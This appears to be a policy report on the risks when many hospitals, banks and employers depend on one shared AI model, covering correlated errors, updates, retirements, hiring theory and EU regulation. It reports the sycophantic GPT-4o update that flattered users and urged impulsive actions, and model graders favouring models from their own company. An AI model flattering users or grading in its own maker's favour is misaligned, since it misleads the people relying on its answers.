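An assessor should count every joint error, whether it occurs because the case is hard for most models or because the shared model has a flaw. If the hospital and the bank both mishandle double-barrelled surnames, the same people are harmed either way. But the remedy depends on the cause. If nearly every model mishandles these names, moving the bank to another vendor will not help much, and it would be better to have staff check those records. An assessor should therefore report both the total overlap and the overlap that remains after adjusting for how difficult the cases are.

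### What data an assessor needs

When errors are fairly common, the simplest method is to give every deployer's system the same test cases. The assessor should test each finished product with its deployer's settings, because a hospital's filters may catch a mistake that the base model makes. Suppose two systems each get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share 0.4 errors on average, so 10 shared errors would be far too many to attribute to chance.

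Using another AI model to mark the answers is risky, because a marker that makes the same mistake as the system under test will count the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as markers gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the marker. People with the relevant expertise should therefore mark at least a sample of the answers.

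To measure systemic rejection, the assessor has to link each person's applications across institutions, which no employer can do from its own files. The national statistics that US employers submit contain only totals, so they can't be used to link applications either. Bommasani and colleagues could do it only because pymetrics held the records of 156 employers under one set of applicant IDs and agreed to share them. Even pymetrics could not see what happened when its applicants applied to companies that used other vendors. Linking records across vendors would require a common identifier and strong privacy protections.

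Rare errors need a different approach, because 1,000 test cases will probably contain none of them. Suppose a note-writing tool makes a certain serious error once in 10,000 uses, and a hospital uses it 2,000 times a month. The hospital can expect one such error every five months. Together, 150 such hospitals would use the tool 300,000 times a month and can expect about 30 errors.

If the errors occur at random, about 123 of the hospitals will see none in a given month, 25 will see one, and only two or three will see more than one. Nearly every hospital that sees an error will therefore think it is an isolated incident. A national body that receives all 30 reports can look for what they have in common.

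Pooling also makes changes much easier to notice. If an update triples the error rate, the average hospital's errors will rise from 0.2 a month to 0.6, and more than half of the hospitals will still see none in the first month. The national count will rise from about seven a week to 21, which is very unlikely to be chance. These figures assume that staff notice and report every error. If they report only one in ten, the monthly total will rise from three to nine, and a few hospitals that are unusually careful about reporting could produce a similar increase.

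The count alone doesn't show that the errors have a common cause, since 150 unrelated tools could also produce 30 errors a month. Each report should therefore include the product, the model version if the hospital knows it, the date and a description of the case. If 25 of the 30 errors involve double-barrelled surnames, or they all begin on the day of an update, a shared fault is much more likely. The assessor also needs to know how often each hospital used the tool, because a hospital with no reports may have hardly used it. Reports are harder to pool when institutions use one model for different tasks, because a misaddressed letter and a delayed payment may not look like the same error.

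Reports should name the institution, because totals can hide local problems. When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the pymetrics positions, no racial group's recommendation rate fell below four fifths of the highest group's, the usual threshold for concern in US employment law. When they examined the positions separately, about 11% fell significantly short of that threshold for Black applicants. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

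## Tracing shared failures when the purposes differ

A hospital that drafts letters and a bank that screens payments have no cases in common, so an assessor can't give both systems the same test and count the shared errors. It makes more sense to start from the model and ask how one fault in it could affect both. According to Weistroffer's paper for the ECB, institutions can share risks through AI even when their tasks differ. This could happen in four ways: through a bias that remains after a vendor adapts the model, through an update, through a security weakness, or through the withdrawal of a model version.

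### A bias that survives adaptation

A provider first pretrains a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. The provider then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Vendors can fine-tune it again, but many only write a prompt, the instructions that accompany each request.

Prompts seem to leave much of a model's bias in place. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested how four models interpret a pronoun in sentences that mention people in two occupations. It measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male, first with plain text prediction and then with a prompt that posed the task as a question. Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. Prompts designed to reduce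 bias did not work consistently.

The correlation describes the pattern of the bias, not its size. Prompting the smallest Llama model reduced its average bias from 28 percentage points to 7 when the sentence made the right answer clear, but the bias stayed close to 50 when the sentence was ambiguous. A bias may therefore do the most damage when the text is ambiguous. The models are now old. The task was also the same before and after prompting, so the experiment does not show a bias carrying over from one kind of work to another.

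Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it might remove more shared failures. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by fine-tuning two pretrained models separately on each of two datasets. They scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

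Other biases come mostly from fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested a model with misleading hints on questions it could otherwise answer. The model switched to the wrong answer 5.3% of the time after pretraining and 57.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) gives a more harmless example. Asked for a random number, a pretrained model favoured 1, while its fine-tuned version favoured 42, an answer that occurs in the fine-tuning data. For biases the paper classes as deeper, the fine-tuned model more often kept the pretrained model's answer.

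It makes little difference to the hospital and the bank which stage caused the fault, because the provider does the pretraining and usually most of the fine-tuning before either gets the model. The stage matters more when vendors fine-tune an open model themselves, because one vendor might remove a fault that another leaves in.

Each deployer can test for a bias in its own work. A bank, for example, can change only the name on a payment and run it through the model again. If the result changes, the bank has found a bias but doesn't know whether it comes from the model or from the bank's own settings. The same bias may also appear in other companies' models. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave models from five providers the same startup pitch many times, changing only the founder's university and a name that suggested gender and origin, and asked how much to invest. Founders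 from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the main test. In a further test of six models on six kinds of business, this advantage was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations. The bias carried over from one industry to another, but the models were making investment decisions every time, so these tests don't show whether it would carry over to a different kind of task.

### Different tasks, same people

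In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used models with different tasks to test whether shared parts make outcomes more alike. They applied an early form of the systemic rejection measure, counting a model's mistake about a person as a rejection.

In one experiment, three simple models used US census data to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers either trained all three models on the same people's records or gave each model a different sample from the same population. They ran a similar test with two models and 1,000 German loan contracts. Error rates were nearly the same either way, but sharing the records usually made the models fail the same individuals more often. Separate samples sometimes produced as many joint failures or more, particularly in the census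 data.

The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some from a base model called CLIP. They expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often than the models trained from scratch, but found the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had no other training data, while CLIP's much broader training data guarded against this.

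The method of adaptation also mattered. Failures were more alike when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They found the same with RoBERTa, a language model, although they could compare only groups, not individuals. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much similarity as full fine-tuning. The proportion of a model that two products share is therefore a poor guide to how alike their failures will be.

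These models were tiny by current standards, and spotting earrings is very different from screening payments. The experiments are still a good reason not to assume that a shared base model always makes failures more similar. They are less reassuring about products that only add a prompt, because prompting leaves the base model unchanged, as did the arrangement that produced the more similar failures.

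### One tendency, three kinds of harm

More recently, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied AI agents working together in coding, hiring and the peer review of research papers. In each case, agents with different roles, usually copies of one model, scored a piece of work, received the others' comments and scored it again, for five rounds. The scores converged, and in most settings their variance fell by about half or more.

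For coding, one agent wrote programs for 280 tasks designed to invite security flaws, and four others reviewed the programs. The overall rate of flaws fell by up to half, so a company that counted only the total would have seen an improvement. But among the programs the reviewers rated fit to use, some types of flaw became more common as the rounds went on, and several of these were the same whichever model the researchers used.

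In the hiring test, the researchers instructed one of four agents to favour certain groups of applicants. The other three agents' scores shifted in the same direction and stayed biased after the researchers withdrew the instruction. In peer review, the gap between the best- and worst-rated fields of research widened over the rounds, and the same fields lost out with every model.

A tendency to converge therefore let security flaws through in one task, preserved a bias in another and exaggerated a preference in the third. This is fairly close to the single fault we are looking for, one that does different harm depending on the purpose. However, the agents exchanged comments within one system, while the hospital's and the bank's models never communicate. The researchers also planted the hiring bias. Mixing models from different families did not solve the problem, so two deployers with unrelated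 models might have it too.

### An update that reaches everyone

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

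OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The automated tests mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

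A hospital secretary and a bank clerk who used ChatGPT that weekend would both have received the new version without choosing it. The danger depended on what they asked. Someone who wanted to stop taking a medicine could come to serious harm if the model agreed, while someone reformatting a table might notice nothing. OpenAI's account concerns a consumer product and does not measure harm to institutions, so it is better evidence of how widely a change can spread than of how much it harms them.

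Institutions often use a model through a programming interface, where a change can be harder to spot. Facchini ran the investment test on an OpenAI model in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same dated model name and identical prompts. Across nine comparisons, the overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

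None of the nine changes was clear by itself under the stricter of Facchini's two tests. The records from 2025 also don't include the name of the model that actually answered. But another run five weeks after the second did not differ detectably from it, so random variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more dramatic result. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

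Local tests can catch some of these changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend that a deployer write down what the model must do, group its tests by type of risk, and hold back any update that falls short in one of the groups. They tried the method with 25 programming prompts on seven versions of Anthropic's Claude. Code for logins and databases mostly held up between versions, but tasks that needed strictly formatted output often failed. An average over all the tests could have hidden those failures.

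One database function passed every test, then failed one of them the next day under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suspect the provider changed something without announcing it. The failure could also have been chance, because in their tests identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

Formatting errors like these would stop the bank's software if it reads the model's output automatically. The hospital might never notice them, because doctors read the model's drafts and can understand them despite a misplaced bracket. Both could test the same update competently and reach opposite conclusions, so the bank can't rely much on the hospital's approval.

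### Pinning a version and releasing in stages

A deployer can avoid unexpected updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a particular dated model. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. Pinning gives the deployer time to test the next version before moving to it.

In October 2026 Facchini reviewed the published terms and documents of six companies that supply or host models. Four offered pinned names, but only Anthropic promised without restriction that the model itself would stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges in its documents that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model. Also in October, Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to the next version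 while keeping the old name available.

Pinning also has a drawback, since a deployer that stays on an old version keeps that version's faults. When the provider retires that version, everyone who pinned it has to move by the same date, so pinning can turn many separate updates into one simultaneous update.

Staged release avoids exposing every deployer to a faulty update at once by giving the update to a few of them first. Suppose 200 deployers use a model and a fault takes five days to notice. If all of them update at once, they run the faulty version for a total of 1,000 deployer-days. If 5% of them go first, ten deployers run it for five days each, a total of 50 deployer-days.

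This assumes that ten deployers notice the fault as quickly as 200 would, which is reasonable if the fault spoils every letter but less so if it is rare. If each deployer uses the model 100 times a day and the fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, there is a 61% chance that the first ten deployers see no errors in five days.

Suppose also that people recognise the fault only after ten errors. All 200 deployers together would reach ten errors in about five days, while the first group would need about 100 days. Exposure to the fault would total 1,000 deployer-days in both cases, so the staged release would not reduce it. In practice, few providers would wait 100 days, so the fault would usually go out to everyone.

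The first group should also include different purposes, because ten hospitals writing letters can't reveal a fault that affects only payments. Even a large and varied group won't help if nobody measures the right thing. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic version, as people often like flattery. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend combining a gradual increase in exposure with simulations, observation and deliberate attempts to find hidden weaknesses.

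### A security weakness

A way around one model's safeguards may work against many products built on it. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. Their report covers agents within a single organisation, so it is only indirect evidence about separate deployers.

The coding experiment by Ganesh and colleagues suggests another way for deployers to share a weakness. If the hospital and the bank both use AI to write software, their programs could contain the same type of flaw even though the programs are unrelated. An attacker who had learned to exploit the flaw in one program could try the same attack on the other. Several of the flaws were common to different models, so the two institutions might share a weakness even if they used different models.

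The purpose affects what an attacker could gain, perhaps private medical details from the hospital and money from the bank. It also affects how easily outsiders can reach the model, because a product that accepts text from the public is more exposed than one that only staff use. A deployer's own filters may block an attack that works elsewhere.

A local security test can show whether a known weakness affects the deployer's product, but it can't rule out weaknesses the testers don't know about. A bank that discovers a new weakness can't tell which other institutions are exposed, and publishing the details to find out would be dangerous.

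### The withdrawal of a model version

In June 2026, a reported security weakness contributed to all users losing access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. According to 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards*, Amazon researchers had told the US government about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

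Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. One greeting got a normal reply, and the next got an error message recommending another Anthropic model. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

Any hospital or bank that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access that evening, however carefully it had tested the model. Its purpose for the model could affect only how long it could manage without it. The error message also directed users to the same alternative. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter, so deployers who had waited for it then had an update to test.

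Planned retirements are more common. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of them, about 16 and 18 months after release, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third model from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI will shut down the fourth in January 2027, 21 months after release. These lifespans roughly match the 12 to 18 months that *AI Assurance* (2026) gives as usual for a version. OpenAI and Mistral, a French provider, each gave three months' notice of a retirement, although their stated policies called for six. (OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons.) None of the contracts that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model.

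*AI Assurance* recommends treating every change of model as a new release. One request may use the model several times, for example for a safety check, a search and the final formatting, and the deployer has to test each use again. Tests designed for the old model may also check for bias in the wrong place. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities only slightly more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An assessor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly gone.

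### How much a difference of purpose protects

Some faults in a shared model harm one deployer but not another, because the two use it for different purposes. A model that confuses the names of two drugs endangers the hospital's patients, but the bank may never send it the name of a drug. Sycophancy may not affect a system that only scores payments, because it has no user to please. Errors with double-barrelled surnames are more likely to affect both the hospital and the bank, because letters and payments both contain names. Withdrawal of the model affects every deployer that uses it, whatever the purpose.

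Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance that a serious fault appears in the shared model, and a 30% chance that any particular use triggers it. The chance that two hospitals with the same use are both harmed in a given year is then 0.3%. For a hospital and a bank, it is 0.09%, if whether one use triggers the fault is unrelated to whether the other does. The difference in purpose reduces the chance of joint harm by 70%. But if the hospital and the bank used unrelated models, each with the same 0.3% risk of harm, the chance of both being harmed would be 0.0009%, a hundredth of their chance with the shared model.

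Differences in purpose do protect against shared failures, but much less than independent causes would. Nobody has measured the 30%, and it will vary widely from one fault to another.

Different purposes can also hide a shared cause. Nogueira and colleagues examined programs written by different AI models and found that, on one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, mostly for the same underlying reason. They call this an "illusion of diversity". Those programs were all meant to do the same job. When the jobs differ, an assessor who sorts incidents by type of harm could easily miss that a misaddressed letter and a delayed payment both began with the same model update.

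## Choosing between one shared model and several

Once an assessor has estimated how badly deployers could fail together, somebody has to decide whether to accept the shared model, add other models or strengthen the fallback. A shared model that is more accurate than the alternatives can still lead to worse decisions overall, even when nothing breaks, so the danger of a rare disaster is not the only reason to give it up.

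### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two employers who each want to hire one person from the same pool. A given candidate is worth the same to both employers, but neither knows how much, so both rely on an imperfect ranking. Each employer can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either employer's staff, but the two groups of staff make their mistakes independently. The employers hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

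The paper illustrates this with two employers and candidates A, B and C. The algorithm ranks A first and C second, while one employer's staff prefer B. If that employer relies on its staff and the other uses the algorithm, they hire B and A. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C. If B is better than C, the shared ranking has made the hires worse.

To see what happens on average, suppose the best candidate is worth 200 to an employer, the next 100 and the last nothing. Staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but the calculation uses one of the paper's own models of ranking, the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. The average value of an employer's hire is then:

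| This employer uses | Other employer uses its staff | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 124.1 | 122.8 |
| The algorithm | 127.9 | 123.7 |

Each employer gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.7, which is less than the 124.1 they would have got if both had used their staff. When the shared list puts the best candidate last, both employers miss her, whereas two separate groups of staff are less likely to make the same mistake. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.6% of the time if both employers use the algorithm and 11.6% if both use staff.

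Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, then however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that an employer choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival leaves better candidates to choose from.

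The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as an employer's own staff. If a rival uses the algorithm, the employer does better relying on its staff, whose judgment is independent of the rival's. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the employer would do better using it too. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good, so two employers who share the algorithm each do as well as one who uses staff while its rival uses the algorithm. An employer who uses staff does better still when its rival also uses staff, so both employers would gain by giving up the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both a definite reason to adopt it, but they are still worse off than if both used staff.

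The range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the example above, both employers adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, sharing it is better for both. The losses in the paper are also small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three employers and four candidates, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect.

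*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) shows that employers who choose freely among the available rankings get at least half the total value that the best possible combination of choices would give them. This holds for any number of employers and algorithms, provided every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Half is a weak guarantee, and it gets weaker as the rankings become more biased.

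### A defence of shared algorithms

Raghavan later defended shared algorithms in a paper with Hedden. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* examines three objections: that monoculture shuts some people out of every opportunity, that it gives people too little or too much control over their prospects, and that it wastes information.

They argue that the choice between one hiring algorithm and several changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With one algorithm, the runner-up at one firm becomes the next firm's first choice, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

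Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that one algorithm could easily be biased against some group, while 90 algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. They reply that when firms use separate algorithms, candidates can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone ranked second by all 90 firms could go unhired if each firm has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to miss out under either system. If we know that every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is more dangerous. If no algorithm is that biased, a whole group could be shut out by bad luck, but only with separate algorithms. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination.

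Separate algorithms give rejected applicants more control, because they can improve their application and send it somewhere that will judge it afresh, but this mostly helps people with the time and money to apply widely. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms used the same language model. Peng and Garg (2023) had predicted this from theory in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*.

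A single algorithm also gives all applicants the same target to game. But when employers use different algorithms, an applicant may do best by learning the tricks of one employer's test rather than by getting better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan also describe a college admissions case in which half of all colleges accept only one entrance test and half accept only another. A student who can afford to prepare for both has twice as many places to apply to. If every college accepts either test, most students have more choices and that student loses the advantage.

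Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information most seriously. Separate algorithms bring in more independent estimates and give an overlooked candidate more chances to be noticed. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms sharing one algorithm of the same quality, but firms sharing one algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did slightly better still. A shared algorithm can therefore match a varied market in principle, but they admit that somebody would have to produce all those estimates, which may cost too much.

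### Where critics and defenders can both be right

In the pymetrics hiring records, more people failed every screening than chance would produce. This is consistent with this defence, because the records show who passed the screenings, not who found work. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the standard rule at pymetrics was to recommend every applicant who scored above 0.5, however many there were. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm shuts more people out if the pass mark is fixed, but they argue that employers have posts to fill and will go down the list until they fill them. A shared screening company can therefore increase the number of people who fail every screening without changing the number who are out of work.

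Hedden and Raghavan also think that passing a screening is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. That seems right for one application, but less so for someone who fails every screening for a year. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, long unemployment makes interviews harder to get. It is probably better for ten people to be out of work for a month each than for one person to be out of work for ten months, although the total is the same. The pymetrics records don't include final hires, so they can't show how often repeated rejection leads to long unemployment.

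The number of jobs filled may also change. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied employers who see the same scores and decide at the same time whom to interview. If ten employers with one interview each all choose the top scorer, they will fill at most one post. When interviews are scarce, employers who take the competition into account fill nearly as many posts as a central planner could. To do so, they need to know how many others are interviewing each person. One employer might need hundreds of past cases to work this out, so Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform has to tell them.

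The defence is hardest to apply where people aren't competing for a limited number of places, as in medicine, which Hedden and Raghavan leave to future work. When an employer turns down one applicant, another gets the job, but when a scribe omits a patient's allergy, nobody else's record becomes safer. Hospitals therefore can't assume that the total harm will be the same whichever system they choose, so the assessor has to count the errors.

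### Buying from several providers

Using several models helps most against outages and withdrawals, as long as the models don't depend on the same cloud region. It helps less against errors, because capable models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

Variety can also matter less than accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 15 firms each hired one of 30 applicants, whose suitability people had rated. Firms hired the best people when they used recent models from five companies, although these models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix. Of the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one model chosen at random. The simulation didn't test having every firm share the single best model, which is the option a buyer would most like to compare with the mix of recent ones.

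### Training models to fail differently

A provider could train several versions of one model so that their errors don't overlap, as an alternative to deployers buying different models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when this is possible for yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer. They ask how often several models trained from one dataset would all get the same person wrong.

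Sometimes the cause is missing data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual work history. If the training data cover 1,000 qualified applicants, there is a 37% chance that none has such a history. Every model trained on those data may then reject such people, no matter how often the provider retrains. With 4,600 qualified applicants in the data, the chance falls to 1%, and with 9,200 it falls to 0.01%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

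In other cases, the error comes from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Retraining with new random choices then helps, but only if the method is stable and more likely than not to make the right decision about the person. Stable means that, with the same random choices, the method would nearly always reach the same decision about that person, even if trained on a different sample of data.

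Let q be the chance that one trained model gets the person wrong, and ρ the chance that its decision changes with the sample. For a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the probability that k models trained on the same data all get the person wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k.

Stability produces variety because, if the sample hardly affects the decision, most of the errors must come from the random choices, which differ from one model to the next.

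If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the chance that three models all fail is at most 2.7%, for at least 90% of datasets. Three independent models would all fail only 0.1% of the time. If q is 45%, the formula gives an upper limit of 100%, which is uninformative. Stable training also needs far more data, and Cohen and colleagues think it is usually more efficient to train each model on a separate part of the data. Each model then learns from fewer examples, but their errors are independent.

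None of this removes a flaw in a base model that several vendors use. Suppose each base model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every product built on it fail for a certain kind of patient, and that the products otherwise work. The chance that three products all fail for those patients is then 10% if they share a base model and 0.1% if their base models are independent. According to Cohen and colleagues, repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair such a flaw. A hospital that buys a finished product can't order new training anyway, so its practical options are to ask what the vendors' models have in common and to arrange a backup.

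### A second model, simple rules or trained staff

Nobody seems to have measured these three backups side by side, so the comparison below depends mostly on how each one works.

| Backup | Cost | Average accuracy | Risk of failing along with the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | A second contract, and new tests whenever either model changes | Usually close to the shared model's | High on hard cases; high in an outage if both use one cloud region or too many deployers switch at once |
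| Simple rules | Some work to write and update, very little to run | Lower, especially on unusual cases | Low in an outage if they run on the deployer's own computers |
| Trained staff | High, because people need pay and regular practice | Often good, but the work is slow | Lower on errors if they judge cases for themselves; high in an outage if deployers need the same temporary staff |

During an outage, a council could replace its claims model with a rule that sends every claim from a household with a baby to a member of staff and leaves the rest in order of arrival. The rule is crude, but the council can test it fully and no provider can change it overnight. Rules can also catch some of a model's errors during normal operation. For example, a hospital could hold any letter that recommends a drug on the patient's allergy list. This would work whenever the list was right, but it would catch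 only the kind of error somebody had anticipated.

People's mistakes overlap less than models' mistakes do. With the correlations Spiro cites for human forecasters, three equally accurate people would be equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones, compared with 1.2 for his three models. This advantage shrinks if people see the model's answer first, as doctors do when they check an AI scribe's notes.

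Keeping staff in reserve is expensive. If a hospital spends £20,000 a year to keep people in practice, and the model fails for three days once in ten years, each day of cover costs about £67,000. That is far too much for routine letters but might be reasonable for emergency care.

Combining rules with staff can be much cheaper, because rules can pick out the work that can't wait. In the earlier rehearsal, the forty hospitals wanted 480 temporary typists and the agencies had 150. If only a quarter of the letters were urgent, the hospitals would need 120 typists, and the agencies could supply them all. A second model from a provider with little spare capacity would not solve the shortage.

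### When to keep the shared model

The more accurate shared model is still the better choice if, over a year and across all deployers,

everyday harm prevented > extra harm expected from joint failures + extra cost of backups.

All three have to be in the same unit, such as money or the harm done by one typical error.

Suppose 100 hospitals together send a million letters a year. The shared model makes a harmful error in 0.2% of them, and a mix of other models would make one in 0.3%, so the shared model prevents 1,000 harmful errors a year. Suppose also that the chance of a serious joint failure is 1% a year with the shared model and 0.2% with the mix, and that backups cost the same either way. The shared model is then better unless one joint failure does at least as much harm as 125,000 ordinary errors (1,000 divided by 0.008, the difference in the annual chance of joint failure).

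This break-even figure is useful because nobody can estimate the harm of a joint failure precisely. A three-day outage would delay about 8,200 letters. Even if every delay were as bad as an ordinary error, the total would be far below 125,000, so the hospitals should keep the shared model and prepare for outages. A fault that spoiled every letter for a month would affect about 83,000 letters. If each spoiled letter did twice the harm of an ordinary error, the total would be about 167,000, and the mix would be better. But if staged release and pooled error reports let the hospitals stop the fault within a week, the harm would fall to about 38,000 and the shared model would be better again. The probabilities are uncertain too, so the assessor should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

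A good average isn't enough if a joint failure would leave people without urgent care. Whether or not the inequality holds, the backup for urgent work must be able to serve all the deployers at once. If it can't, they should not all depend on the model for that work. Similarly, anyone the model could shut out of every bank or employer needs a review by a person who hasn't seen the model's result.

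The assessor should also measure the accuracy advantage on the deployers' own cases and check that it holds for the groups most likely to suffer from errors. Where deployers compete for the same people, as employers do, a small advantage may not be enough. In the hiring example, an algorithm that was three percentage points better than staff at picking the best candidate left both employers worse off, while one that was four points better would have helped them both.

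## Deciding who must assess the whole

To choose between one shared model and several, an assessor needs to know who uses the model, how often they fail together and how much backup they would all want at once. Other organisations hold most of this information. Whoever assesses the whole system must be able to obtain it and to act on a bad result.

| Possible assessor | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can change |
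|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every version, and the faults its direct customers report | Whatever its contracts allow | The model, and when each customer gets an update |
| Large deployer | Its own sites, and what its vendors disclose | Disclosure from vendors that want its business | Its own purchases, settings and fallbacks |
| Sector supervisor | The records of the institutions it supervises | Reports and tests from those institutions, and in finance from some suppliers | The conditions on which institutions use a supplier |
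| Cross-sector authority | What supervisors and providers send it | Depends on the law, and few such bodies exist | A provider's practices for all customers, if it has the power |

The provider is the natural first choice because it can correct a fault for every customer at once. But it may not know which institutions buy its model through vendors, and it can't make a hospital reveal its plans for an outage. It also has a conflict of interest, since the most useful finding might be that too many institutions depend on its product.

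A large deployer, such as a national health service or an international bank, can compare results across its own sites and insist that vendors name their base models. But it has no right to a rival's error records, and competition lawyers might object if rivals shared them. Assessing the whole therefore falls to public bodies, whose powers depend on the law.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, write instructions for it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and warn the provider and the authorities if the system seems dangerous.

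These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

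Suppose the imaginary hospital, council and bank were in the EU. The council's claims software would probably count as high-risk because it affects who gets benefits. The bank's payment screening would not, since the Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. The hospital's letter drafting isn't on the list of high-risk uses, although a hospital tool that counts as a medical device might come under the product rules. So even after 2027, most of these duties would apply to only one of the three institutions.

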